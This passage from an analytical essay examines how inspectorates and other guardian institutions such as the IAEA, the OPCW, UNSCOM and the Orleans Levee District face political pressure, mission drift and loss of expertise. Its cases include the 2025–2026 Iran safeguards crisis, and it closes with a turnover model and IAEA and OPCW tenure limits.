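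A government that doesn't pay its dues can lose its vote. In June 2026, one Board member could not vote on a resolution about Iran because it was behind on its payments (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). The resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, so the missing vote would not have changed the outcome.

Member states can also remove an inspectorate's head. The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became the first Director-General of the OPCW in 1997, and its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid about 22 percent of the budget, demanded that he leave. It accused him of bad management and of seeking inappropriate roles for the organization. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was building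 a case for war.

A first attempt to oust José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, failed in its Executive Council. A special conference of all the members then dismissed him in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, the motion passed even though slightly fewer than half of the states that took part had voted for it.

Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that international officials cannot be independent if member states may dismiss them at will. It awarded him his lost pay and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then his successor had been running the OPCW for a year. Later heads of inspectorates know that the governments that wanted Bustani gone succeeded at trivial expense.

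Governments can avoid such a fight by electing someone sympathetic to them. Rauf said that many people saw Yukiya Amano, who became the IAEA's Director General in 2009, as closer to the United States than his predecessor, and that some evidence appeared to support this view. In a leaked cable from October 2009, American diplomats reported Amano's assurance that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision. A new head has good reason to flatter the largest contributor, so the cable is not proof that he altered any report, but it did lasting harm to the agency's reputation in Tehran.

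### Intelligence and the state-level approach

The IAEA's older method was to check the facilities a state had declared. Even when carried out perfectly, this method could miss a secret plant, as it did in Iraq before 1991. From about 2005 the Secretariat moved towards what it now calls the state-level approach, which considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

Analysts list the ways a country could get from its existing facilities to a weapon and look for the missing steps. A country that has uranium mines and a reactor but cannot enrich uranium, for example, would need centrifuges. If it starts buying suitable parts on the black market, the agency can ask why before anyone has built a plant. The Secretariat also expected to save money, because understanding a country better might reduce the need for field inspections.

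This approach needs information from outside the declared sites, and some of it comes from the intelligence services of member states. According to Rauf, these states often insist that the agency hide both the material and its origin from the accused state. That state then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence. From 2005, for instance, the United States showed the IAEA documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. The agency reported in 2008 that it could not give Iran copies because it had none. Iran dismissed the material as forged.

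The IAEA can sometimes verify intelligence independently, although Rauf also told Gevorgyan that by definition it cannot. In March 2003 the agency showed that documents supplied by the United States about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. A tip can also lead to evidence that inspectors gather themselves. Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, in 2018, and the following year the IAEA took samples there, analysed them and found traces of uranium.

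Even if an inspectorate checks every tip, its findings still depend on who sends the tips. Suppose that intelligence services send the agency 50 tips about one country and none about another, and that one tip in ten is right. An honest inspectorate will find five violations in the first country and none in the second, even if both have committed the same number. The governments with the best intelligence services can therefore bias the agency's findings without falsifying anything. Russia is suspicious of the state-level approach partly for this reason and partly because American weapons laboratories helped to fund the work behind it.

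Member states can also use an inspectorate to gather intelligence for themselves. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of what it had, so UNSCOM accepted experts and eavesdropping equipment from governments to learn how Iraq was hiding it. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used these operations for its own spying. The Washington Post reported that for three years American agents had used equipment hidden in UNSCOM's camera network to listen to the Iraqi military, without the commission's knowledge.

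For years Iraq had accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying, and it turned out to be partly right. UNSCOM probably could not have overcome Iraq's concealment without help from intelligence services, but those services worked for governments that wanted to weaken or overthrow Iraq's leaders. Information about where the leaders hid weapons was also useful for finding the leaders themselves. The inspectors left in December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and Iraq did not readmit UN inspectors until November 2002.

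### The vote before the bombing

As a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran promised not to make nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. For years the IAEA inspected it more intensively than almost any other country. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, put the effort at hundreds of inspections and more than 1,000 person-days a year.

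Before it was bombed, Iran had already reduced the IAEA's access. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). It removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, when the agency's Board passed a resolution criticizing it.

The long-running dispute was about work that Iran abandoned in the early 2000s. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors had found traces of undeclared nuclear material, which they linked to that work, and they judged Iran's explanations not technically credible. The Secretariat set out these findings in a report on 31 May 2025, but also wrote that it had no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear weapons programme.

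On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution, which was based on a report the Board had requested in an earlier resolution.

The Board chose the formal term "non-compliance", whereas the Secretariat had described some of Iran's behaviour as contrary to its obligations. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements define the term, and that the IAEA's governing bodies have never tried to agree on a definition. This lets the Board judge each case on its facts, but it also lets people read a finding of non-compliance as proof of a secret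 bomb programme. The June 2025 finding meant that Iran had failed to cooperate fully over old material at undeclared sites.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the agency knew to be operating. Iran had just declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the attacks prevented an inspection planned for 13 June. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

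Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking, and nobody has shown that it would have held back if the vote had gone the other way. But because the bombing followed the report and the vote, Iran's government became convinced that the agency had helped prepare the attack.

### How Iran shut the inspectors out

In early July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Darya Dolzikova described its conditions in *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Iran wanted assurances about its sovereignty and the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists, and recognition of a right to enrich uranium. The law did not specify who should give these assurances, and the IAEA could not have given most of them. In practice, Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides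 on each request from the inspectors.

On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming safeguards, but set no timetable. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. On 20 November the IAEA's Board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, 3 voted against and 12 abstained (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran then formally terminated the Cairo agreement.

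Iran had responded similarly to earlier votes. After a resolution in November 2024, it announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. After the June 2025 vote, it announced a new enrichment site. A government that controls access can punish every adverse finding, so Board members who want the inspectors to stay have a reason to abstain. If they abstain, though, the Board will rarely find against a state that is willing to retaliate.

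On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were hit in this second war. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reports that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to follow, but that a senior Iranian diplomat replied that inspectors would not see the bombed sites before a final agreement and practical steps to end all sanctions. Fighting resumed in July, and the 60 days set aside for negotiating a final agreement ended on 17 August without one.

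The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged Council action unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it. At the Board's November meeting, Grossi said that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

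In early December 2026 neither Iran nor the United States had changed its position. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that talks could resume if Washington was serious, and that the June memorandum could serve as their basis. The same day, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy promised to break the American blockade (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

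### What the agency no longer knows

Inspectors keep track of nuclear material by counting it, sealing it and watching it between visits, so that each count builds on the last. They call this continuity of knowledge. Once it is lost, they cannot assume the material is where they last saw it.

The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms. That contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock could supply about ten after further enrichment. It would fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026 they had been unable to do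 so for 17 months.

Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of this uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellites can show trucks at a tunnel entrance, but not how much uranium is inside. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board noted the Secretariat's report that it could draw no conclusion for 2025 about Iran's previously declared nuclear material.

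### Iran's case and the reply

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, gave Iran's fullest defence before the September vote. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), he accused the Secretariat of "politically influenced reporting" and the Board of serving the aggressor. He noted that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons, and argued that treaty law excuses a state from obligations that war has made impossible to perform. He also said that in 25 years the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material. Two months later he said that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

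This is partly right. Inspectors could not work under bombardment, and the attacks interrupted measurements that had covered Iran's declared enriched uranium until June 2025. Iran also has reason to fear that details it gives inspectors could reach its enemies, as Iraq's did through UNSCOM. In 2026 it complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

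But Iran's terms go beyond what would make inspections possible. It has demanded a peace agreement, which might make the bombed sites safe to visit, but also the lifting of sanctions, which would not make inspectors any safer. The United States and its three European partners told the Board in November that no technical reason now prevented access, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran could also send the agency a written account of its uranium without admitting anyone, although this might help an enemy choose targets. The absence of any reported diversion proves little about the period since June 2025, because inspectors could not look.

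Iran also blamed Grossi for not acting to prevent and deter the attacks. According to RUSI's commentary, this misreads, perhaps deliberately, what a technical agency can do. The IAEA can assess whether a state keeps its safeguards agreement, but it cannot enforce the agreement or stop a military attack. Grossi has likewise refused to blame Russia by name for endangering the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which has exasperated the Ukrainians. He condemned attacks on nuclear sites in both wars. If he were serving Washington, he would have had good reason to name Russia.

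Dolzikova concedes that the charge of politicization has some merit when applied to the Board, where Western governments requested the report, proposed the resolution and won a divided vote. Russia and China are no more neutral. Rauf observed that Western members dwell on what Iran withholds and give it little credit for what it provides, while Russia and China do the opposite.

The votes suggest that the Western group did not simply command a fixed majority:

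| Board vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Rauf |
| November 2025: call for information on uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | Davenport |
| June 2026: renewed demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | IAEA |
| September 2026: report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Arms Control Association |

The Board's membership changes only in September, after the General Conference, so the same 35 states cast the last three votes. Support grew by four and abstentions fell by four, even though the United States had attacked Iran again in the meantime. Some governments may have lost patience with Iran and others may have yielded to American pressure, and the totals fit either explanation.

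### Telling bias from distrust and exclusion

An inspectorate may be biased, impartial but widely thought biased, or impartial but denied access. These problems need different remedies, and a government under investigation has an interest in making them hard to tell apart. New leadership might correct bias, but it would not help inspectors who cannot enter the country.

The best evidence of bias would be errors that consistently favour the same governments, which researchers can look for once the truth comes out. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme there. This contradicted the United States, its largest contributor, and searches after the invasion proved the IAEA right. In May 2025 the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a current weapons programme in Iran. That statement was also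 unhelpful to governments that wanted to bomb the country, and a biased Secretariat would probably have left it out.

Another test is whether similar cases are treated alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The small amount and South Korea's later cooperation with the inspectors may explain this, but South Korea is also an American ally, so Iran can point to a double standard. A fair comparison would have to match states by what they did and how they responded, and there are too few cases for a confident answer. It would also test the Board more than the Secretariat, whose inspectors had reported the South Korean experiments in detail.

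Outsiders have no good way to test for bias in the part of the Secretariat's work that rests on secret intelligence. The IAEA could let independent reviewers with security clearances compare the tips it received with the ones it pursued and the ones that proved correct. If it pursued weak tips about some countries and ignored strong ones about others, that would be evidence of bias. If it applied the same standard to every country but still investigated some more than others, the imbalance would more likely reflect which tips governments had chosen to send.

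When an inspectorate is sound but distrusted, its findings hold up under such checks, while states' opinions of it follow their alliances. A change of leader may then alter its reputation without altering its methods. Rauf thinks this has happened at the agency under Grossi, and says its members again regard it as technically independent on safeguards. UNSCOM was in a worse position. Much of its technical work was good, but the distrust had a sound basis because a member state had used it for spying. American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq after 2003, which suggests that UNSCOM had achieved more disarmament than it could prove.

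Exclusion is the easiest of these conditions to recognize, because anyone can count the sites visited and the months missed. The inspectorate's reports on the gap also help show whether it is taking sides. Declaring the missing uranium diverted, or safely buried, would go beyond its evidence to suit one side. The IAEA has done neither, and it kept inspecting Bushehr, where Iran let it in. The evidence on Iran therefore suggests that Iran has shut out a mostly sound Secretariat, and that members of the Board overseeing it vote partly on political grounds.

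Regaining access would not fully repair the damage. The agency could compare what it found with its prewar records, which include a count of tagged cylinders, but the bombing may have burst some cylinders and scattered their contents through the rubble. If inspectors could account for only 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, they might never learn whether the missing 40.9 kilograms, almost enough for a bomb, had been lost in the attacks or hidden afterwards.

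## When the task changes or procedure replaces it

Companies and governments divert guardians to serve their own ends, but a guardian can also lose its purpose without anyone intending it. A legislature may give it extra tasks that take up its time and money. It may finish its original task and look for another. Or its staff may keep meeting a target after they have forgotten what the target was for.

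### The levee board's other businesses

Louisiana created the Orleans Levee District in 1879 to protect New Orleans from floods. In the early twentieth century the district reclaimed land from Lake Pontchartrain and sold it to pay for levees, which drew it into the property business. State law allowed it, unlike other levee districts, to run commercial ventures. By 2005 it operated an airport and two marinas, and its tenants included a riverboat casino and a karate club.

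In August of that year Hurricane Katrina broke through the city's flood defences. The *Levees* chapter of a US Senate committee's report on the disaster describes a board that had recently spent more time discussing its businesses than flood control. In the year to June 2005 the district collected about $24 million in property taxes and $14 million from its businesses, and it held $21 million in unallocated funds. Yet its emergency operations centre was at the airport, which lay outside the levees and had flooded in a hurricane in 1998. The chief engineer said there was never any funding to move the centre. In 2003 the district spent $2.4 million repairing a fountain. When Katrina struck, the centre flooded, and the staff there couldn't help with the breaches until rescuers had fetched them, mostly by boat.

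A train had wrecked one of the floodgates in 2004. The railway provided money for repairs, and in April 2005 the board's president called the gate an emergency, but it was still broken when the storm arrived. Each year officials from the district, the Army Corps of Engineers and other bodies inspected at least a hundred miles of levees and walls by motorcade in about four hours. In 2005 they left out the walls along two drainage canals because cars could not reach them.

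Those canal walls collapsed during Katrina, causing at least $27 billion of property damage. But the district's neglect probably did not cause the collapse. Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2015), in *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee*, found no evidence that poor maintenance contributed and traced the collapse to the Corps, which had designed the walls. The walls rested on steel sheets driven into the soil. When the Corps tested such sheets in the 1980s, a tarpaulin hid the gap that opened between the steel and the soil, and the engineers misread the result. They concluded that the sheets needed to go only 17 feet deep instead of 31 to 46, which saved about $100 million. The wall at the 17th Street Canal gave way while the water was still about five feet below the top.

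One of the four researchers belonged to Levees.org, a local group that campaigns to hold the Corps responsible. But two of the others had led a 2006 investigation that put part of the blame on the board. They changed their minds after more evidence appeared, including the minutes of the board's engineering committee. The New Orleans radio station WWNO (2025) notes that the Corps's own 2006 report also put most of the blame on the Corps.

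The extra businesses therefore do more to explain why the district was unprepared for a flood than why the flood happened. They may also have deprived the city of a second opinion on its defences. In 1965 Congress had made the Corps responsible for designing and building them, leaving the district to pay 30 percent of the cost and maintain the finished structures. By 2005 the district employed only three engineers. The Corps had dropped its outside panel of soil experts in 1978 to save money, so nobody independent reviewed the test. Louisiana has since replaced the local boards with two regional authorities, whose members must have relevant professional expertise.

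### Two mandates in one agency

A state can take a marina away from a levee board, but some extra tasks are part of the deal that created the institution. Since 1957 the IAEA's Statute has required the agency both to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to check that states do not use the technology for weapons. The United States and Japan separated promotion from regulation at home, but this would be harder for the IAEA. The former IAEA official David Fischer explains in his 1997 history of the agency that nuclear power was a distant prospect for most of its developing members. They wanted help with nuclear techniques in farming, medicine and research, and without that help they would have had less reason to support an inspectorate.

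The two mandates still compete. A 1995 funding formula exempted poorer members from paying for any rise in the safeguards budget above inflation, so richer states had to finance most of any expansion. The agency also had to inspect countries it was helping, including Iran, which was among the leading recipients of its technical assistance between 1986 and 1995.

In *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, Findlay (2021) suggests that some parts of the agency may not regard safeguards as its most important work. He wants the Director General to correct this without making developing countries fear for their own priorities. But he does not list the double mandate among the causes of the agency's worst failure, in Iraq before 1991. The conflict of interest is real, but there is little evidence that it has distorted inspections.

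### When the task is finished

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. By the mid-1950s, research it funded had helped produce a vaccine, and the foundation was about to lose its reason to exist. In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied its volunteer fundraisers. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how the foundation's success raised the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills expected the foundation to adapt because its volunteers already valued it as more than a campaign against one disease.

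In 1958 the foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis, and promised to keep helping polio patients as long as they needed it. It renamed itself the March of Dimes in 1979. This was a sensible use of a working organization, and the foundation made the change openly. It could also safely move on because doctors and health departments could carry out the vaccinations. A guardian often has no one else to take over its work. If its staff are as attached to their organization as the volunteers were, they may give it a new cause while the old hazard is only dormant.

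The OPCW faced a similar question in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that states had declared. *The Centre for Chemistry and Technology and the Future of the OPCW* (2024), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, concluded that the organization had to adjust to a new role. Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, acknowledged that it had completed the primary mission its founders envisioned but argued that the world still needed it (*In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*, 2024).

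The treaty supports him, though the head of any organization could be expected to say the same. OPCW's *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons* points out that the convention aims to exclude any possibility of chemical weapons being used, which means stopping new ones as well as destroying old ones. The organization still monitors weapons factories converted to other uses. In 2023 it opened a laboratory and training centre, for which SIPRI proposed work on chemical forensics and on new technology that could make weapons easier to produce.

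Events have supported the case too. In 2024 and 2025 the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained a riot-control gas, which the treaty bans as a weapon of war. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, the organization said that chemical weapons work might have taken place at more than 100 sites the old government had not declared.

The OPCW therefore has plenty left to do, but the work requires different habits. When inspectors watch a state destroy its stockpile, they know where the weapons are and how many to expect, but they have to search for hidden weapons without that information.

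### Correct accounts in Iraq

In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), the sociologist Robert Merton explained how a means can replace an end, which he called the displacement of goals. A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so it trains them to be devoted to its rules. To be safe, it instils more devotion than the work needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Promotion by seniority also rewards caution. Officials come to value the rules for their own sake, and then cannot adapt to cases the rule-makers did not foresee.

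His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had been in Antarctica with an American expedition and so had not lived continuously in the United States for five years.

Merton argued from examples and did not measure how common the problem is. Strict rules that remove officials' discretion also leave them little to sell to companies, a benefit his essay mostly takes for granted. But the IAEA's work in Iraq shows how serious the problem he described can become.

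Iraq had joined the NPT and declared its research reactors and their fuel. IAEA inspectors measured this material and found that it matched Iraq's records. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium it had never declared. According to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, it tried at least five methods and spent more than $1 billion. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the inspectors visited regularly.

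Suppose a state declares 100 kilograms of uranium and inspectors find 100 kilograms. They would find the same amount if the state had another 500 kilograms hidden elsewhere, so the match is evidence about hidden material only if that material had to come from the declared stock. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, explains in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's book that the IAEA expected any secret programme to depend on material diverted from declared sites, where inspectors could detect the loss. However, Iraq's enrichment programme did not need diverted material.

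After the Gulf War of 1991, the old routine at first seemed to confirm that all was well. Iraqi officials readily showed inspectors where they had put the declared material and helped verify it, and the IAEA Bulletin (1992) recalled that the first signs were good. By mid-1993 the agency had accounted for all the declared material, and its inspectors, with much wider powers from the UN Security Council, had also uncovered the secret programme.

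The accounting could detect some diversions, including one that Iraq attempted. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their engineers to build a bomb within six months from the highly enriched fuel that was under safeguards. The work fell behind, and allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. The accounting could not detect Iraq's much larger effort, which used other material.

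### How the purpose narrowed

Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, so the law did not limit inspectors to what Iraq had declared. When states negotiated the model for such agreements in the early 1970s, they rejected a South African proposal to limit the agreements to declared material, according to Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), in which Findlay summarizes his research. But Rudolf Rometsch, who then headed the Safeguards Department, recalled that the same negotiations ruled out looking for secret facilities, so states designed a verification system narrower than their commitment.

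Later staff learned the safeguards system and mistook it for the promise it was meant to uphold. Findlay reports that when the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the IAEA in 1985, she was surprised that even staff in its legal office assumed safeguards concerned only material that states had declared. The British expert Roger Howsley once asked his boss why anyone would divert material they had declared, and his boss replied that he would eventually understand.

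Findlay calls this "cultural drift" and thinks there were more than enough causes to explain it. Inspectors with an engineering background preferred material they could measure. Member states nominated the inspectors, and skill at investigation was not a criterion. The agency could not officially use press reports or intelligence, so it received little information that might have raised doubts. It could request special inspections at undeclared locations but had never done so. Because it had found no major violation before Iraq, its method appeared to work.

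This only partly fits Merton's theory. The officials he describes cling to rules out of habit, pride and concern for their careers, but the inspectors were also doing what most governments wanted. Findlay also relies largely on insiders' memories. One of these insiders, Rich Hooper, tried in 1993 to find out why the agency had concentrated on declared material, and decided there was no answer. Another reason to doubt how much the culture mattered is that, as Fischer notes, national intelligence agencies apparently missed Iraq's programme too. More suspicious inspectors might not have found it either.

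### The reforms

In July 1991 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, told the Board that the agency could uncover secret nuclear work if it had information (including from intelligence services) about where to look, a right to visit suspect sites at short notice, and the support of the Security Council. North Korea soon showed how much the agency depended on the last two. When inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration, the agency asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused and in 1993 threatened to leave the NPT, as the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* recounts.

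The IAEA began to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It started using satellite images and published sources, and its laboratories learned to identify as little as a millionth of a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium in dust. The Additional Protocol gave inspectors more information and wider access. According to an article in the agency's own bulletin, inspectors with these powers in 1991 would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for a site they already visited, but less certain for plants elsewhere. States can also refuse the Protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did.

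Findlay thinks the IAEA's culture now suits its mission much better. But according to VCDNP's *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture*, an account of his book launch in Vienna, he said large shifts in culture often follow a shock. An institution that guards against catastrophe should not have to wait for a shock before its culture changes. Findlay recommends that the IAEA commission outside experts to survey its staff, because nobody knows what assumptions the staff now work by. The agency already advises national nuclear organizations to consider their culture when they reorganize.

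### Adaptation or drift?

La Porte expected guardians to adapt. A change can reasonably be called adaptation rather than drift if it meets two conditions. First, someone with the authority to change the mission decided on it openly. Second, the original hazard is at least as well covered as before, by the same institution or another, according to evidence other than the institution's own routine measures.

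The polio foundation passes both parts of the test. The Orleans Levee District passes only the first, because the state had openly authorized its businesses but the flood defences suffered. The IAEA before 1991 fails both, because no governing body had voted to disregard undeclared material and nobody else was reliably looking for it. The agency's later reforms changed its methods far more than the earlier drift had, but they brought it closer to the original terms of its agreements.

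It is too early to judge the OPCW. Its new work falls within the treaty, but a busy laboratory would not make up for losing the inspectors who can investigate a suspect site at short notice. The NRC's new mission statement, which Congress ordered, also passes the first part of the test, and so might the new mandates that governments have announced for their AI institutes. But an institution can change its mission openly and still stop watching the original hazard.

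The second part of the test is harder to apply when disasters are rare, but people can look for neglected duties before one happens. In the spring of 2005, anyone at the levee board's meeting could have asked why the floodgate was still broken. In 1990, a member of the IAEA's Board could have asked how much of Tuwaitha the inspectors had seen, and learned that they went into only 4 of its 85 buildings.

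## Losing the people who know how

An institution can keep its purpose and still lose the ability to serve it when experienced people leave. Their files remain, but they take with them much of their tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people learn from colleagues and by doing a job, and that documents only partly capture. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compare tacit knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most people can ride, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions.

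### What weapons designers could not write down

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of American nuclear weapons designers, based on interviews with staff at Los Alamos and Livermore. The laboratories' computer programs for modelling a weapon ran to as many as a million lines. The designers insisted that these programs had not replaced human judgment, because the programs were approximations and it took experience to know which results to trust. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 book that includes a version of the study, that one designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but found it "too dynamic".

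Much of this judgment went into routine work. Parts pick up small nicks and scratches in the factory, and scrapping or fully testing every damaged part would cost too much. The factories therefore asked designers at the laboratories to decide whether each flaw mattered, since no manual could have covered every possible scratch. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled about 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

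A recruit who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Recruits learned by working with senior designers, who checked their results, and colleagues reviewed every design extensively before it went into production. The knowledge therefore belonged partly to the group, and a laboratory that kept its best designer but lost everyone who could find that designer's mistakes would have lost a good deal of its competence.

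The group was also small. One interviewee counted about 50 good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about 70.

MacKenzie warns that this testimony may be self-interested. Some of it came from people who were fighting a ban on nuclear testing and had good reason to call their skills irreplaceable, since their profession was under threat. The designers also worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, so simpler work may depend less on judgment. But the claim that training takes years is believable.

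### A simple model of turnover

Suppose an agency has a constant number of staff. Each year a share *q* of them leaves, and recruits with no experience take their places. Of the people who joined in any given year, a fraction (1 − *q*)^*T* will still be there *T* years later. Adding up everyone who joined at least *T* years ago gives the share of the staff with that much service:

*q*(1 − *q*)^*T* + *q*(1 − *q*)^(*T*+1) + … = (1 − *q*)^*T*.

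At an agency where 5 percent of staff leave each year, about 60 percent of the staff will have at least ten years' service. At one where 15 percent leave, only about 20 percent will. To have 50 people with that much experience, the first agency needs about 84 staff and the second about 254. The second agency's 50 veterans would have about 200 less experienced colleagues to teach, most of whom would leave before reaching ten years themselves.

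A limit on length of service has a larger effect. If everyone must leave after seven years, nobody ever reaches ten. For any *T* below seven, the share with at least *T* years' service becomes

[(1 − *q*)^*T* − (1 − *q*)^7] / [1 − (1 − *q*)^7],

where *q* now covers only those who leave before they have to.

| Share leaving by choice each year | At least 5 years' service, no limit | At least 10 years' service, no limit | At least 5 years' service, seven-year limit |
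|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 25% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 22% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 18% |

Under a seven-year limit on service, one-seventh of the staff would have to leave each year even if nobody left early, and only two-sevenths would have five years' service or more. Making staff happier would do little to keep experience in the agency, because the limit removes most of the people who would have stayed.

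In the model, everyone is equally likely to leave, whatever their age or length of service. In practice, new recruits often leave sooner than veterans, which would give an agency more experienced staff than the model predicts for the same overall turnover. Retirement has the opposite effect because it mostly removes veterans. Agencies can also hire people who learned the job elsewhere, though few employers outside government teach treaty inspection.

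The model also assumes that the agency replaces everyone who leaves, which the NRC has not done since 2025. Average experience can be misleading when an agency stops hiring. After ten years without recruits, all the remaining staff have at least ten years' service, so they look more expert than ever, but there are no newer staff learning to replace them.

### Tenure limits at the IAEA and the OPCW

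Both main treaty inspectorates limit how long most professional staff may stay. The IAEA's *Professional staff* says that a first contract typically lasts three years and that total service "shall normally be seven years". The reasons it gives are that member states get their nationals back with new expertise and the agency gets a steady supply of fresh knowledge.

The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions. In 2012 the United Nations' Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies are run, recommended more transparency in how the IAEA granted long-term contracts to professional staff (JIU (2012)). Exceptions help the agency retain knowledge, but they also let managers grant a valuable favour. An inspector who hopes for a long-term contract may hesitate to contradict the manager who decides.

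New inspectors must learn the job quickly. In the IAEA's recruitment notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), structured training lasts six months, about 7 percent of a seven-year stay. Inspectors also move between divisions. According to another IAEA notice, this broadens their experience, promotes a shared culture and keeps them impartial.

There is a good case for tenure limits. Turnover makes corrupt bargains between individuals harder to sustain, and newcomers may notice what veterans take for granted, as Laura Rockwood did at the IAEA in 1985. But the agency went on checking only declared material for years after she arrived, so fresh staff alone did not correct the mistake. Tenure limits also force every inspector to find another job soon. Many will look for one at home, and those who expect to work for their government again have some reason not to offend it.

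The OPCW has applied its limit more strictly. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023), by two ambassadors who led negotiations on the subject, explains that the seven-year maximum covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services. Support staff are exempt, and a separate decision in 2022 dealt with rehiring inspectors.

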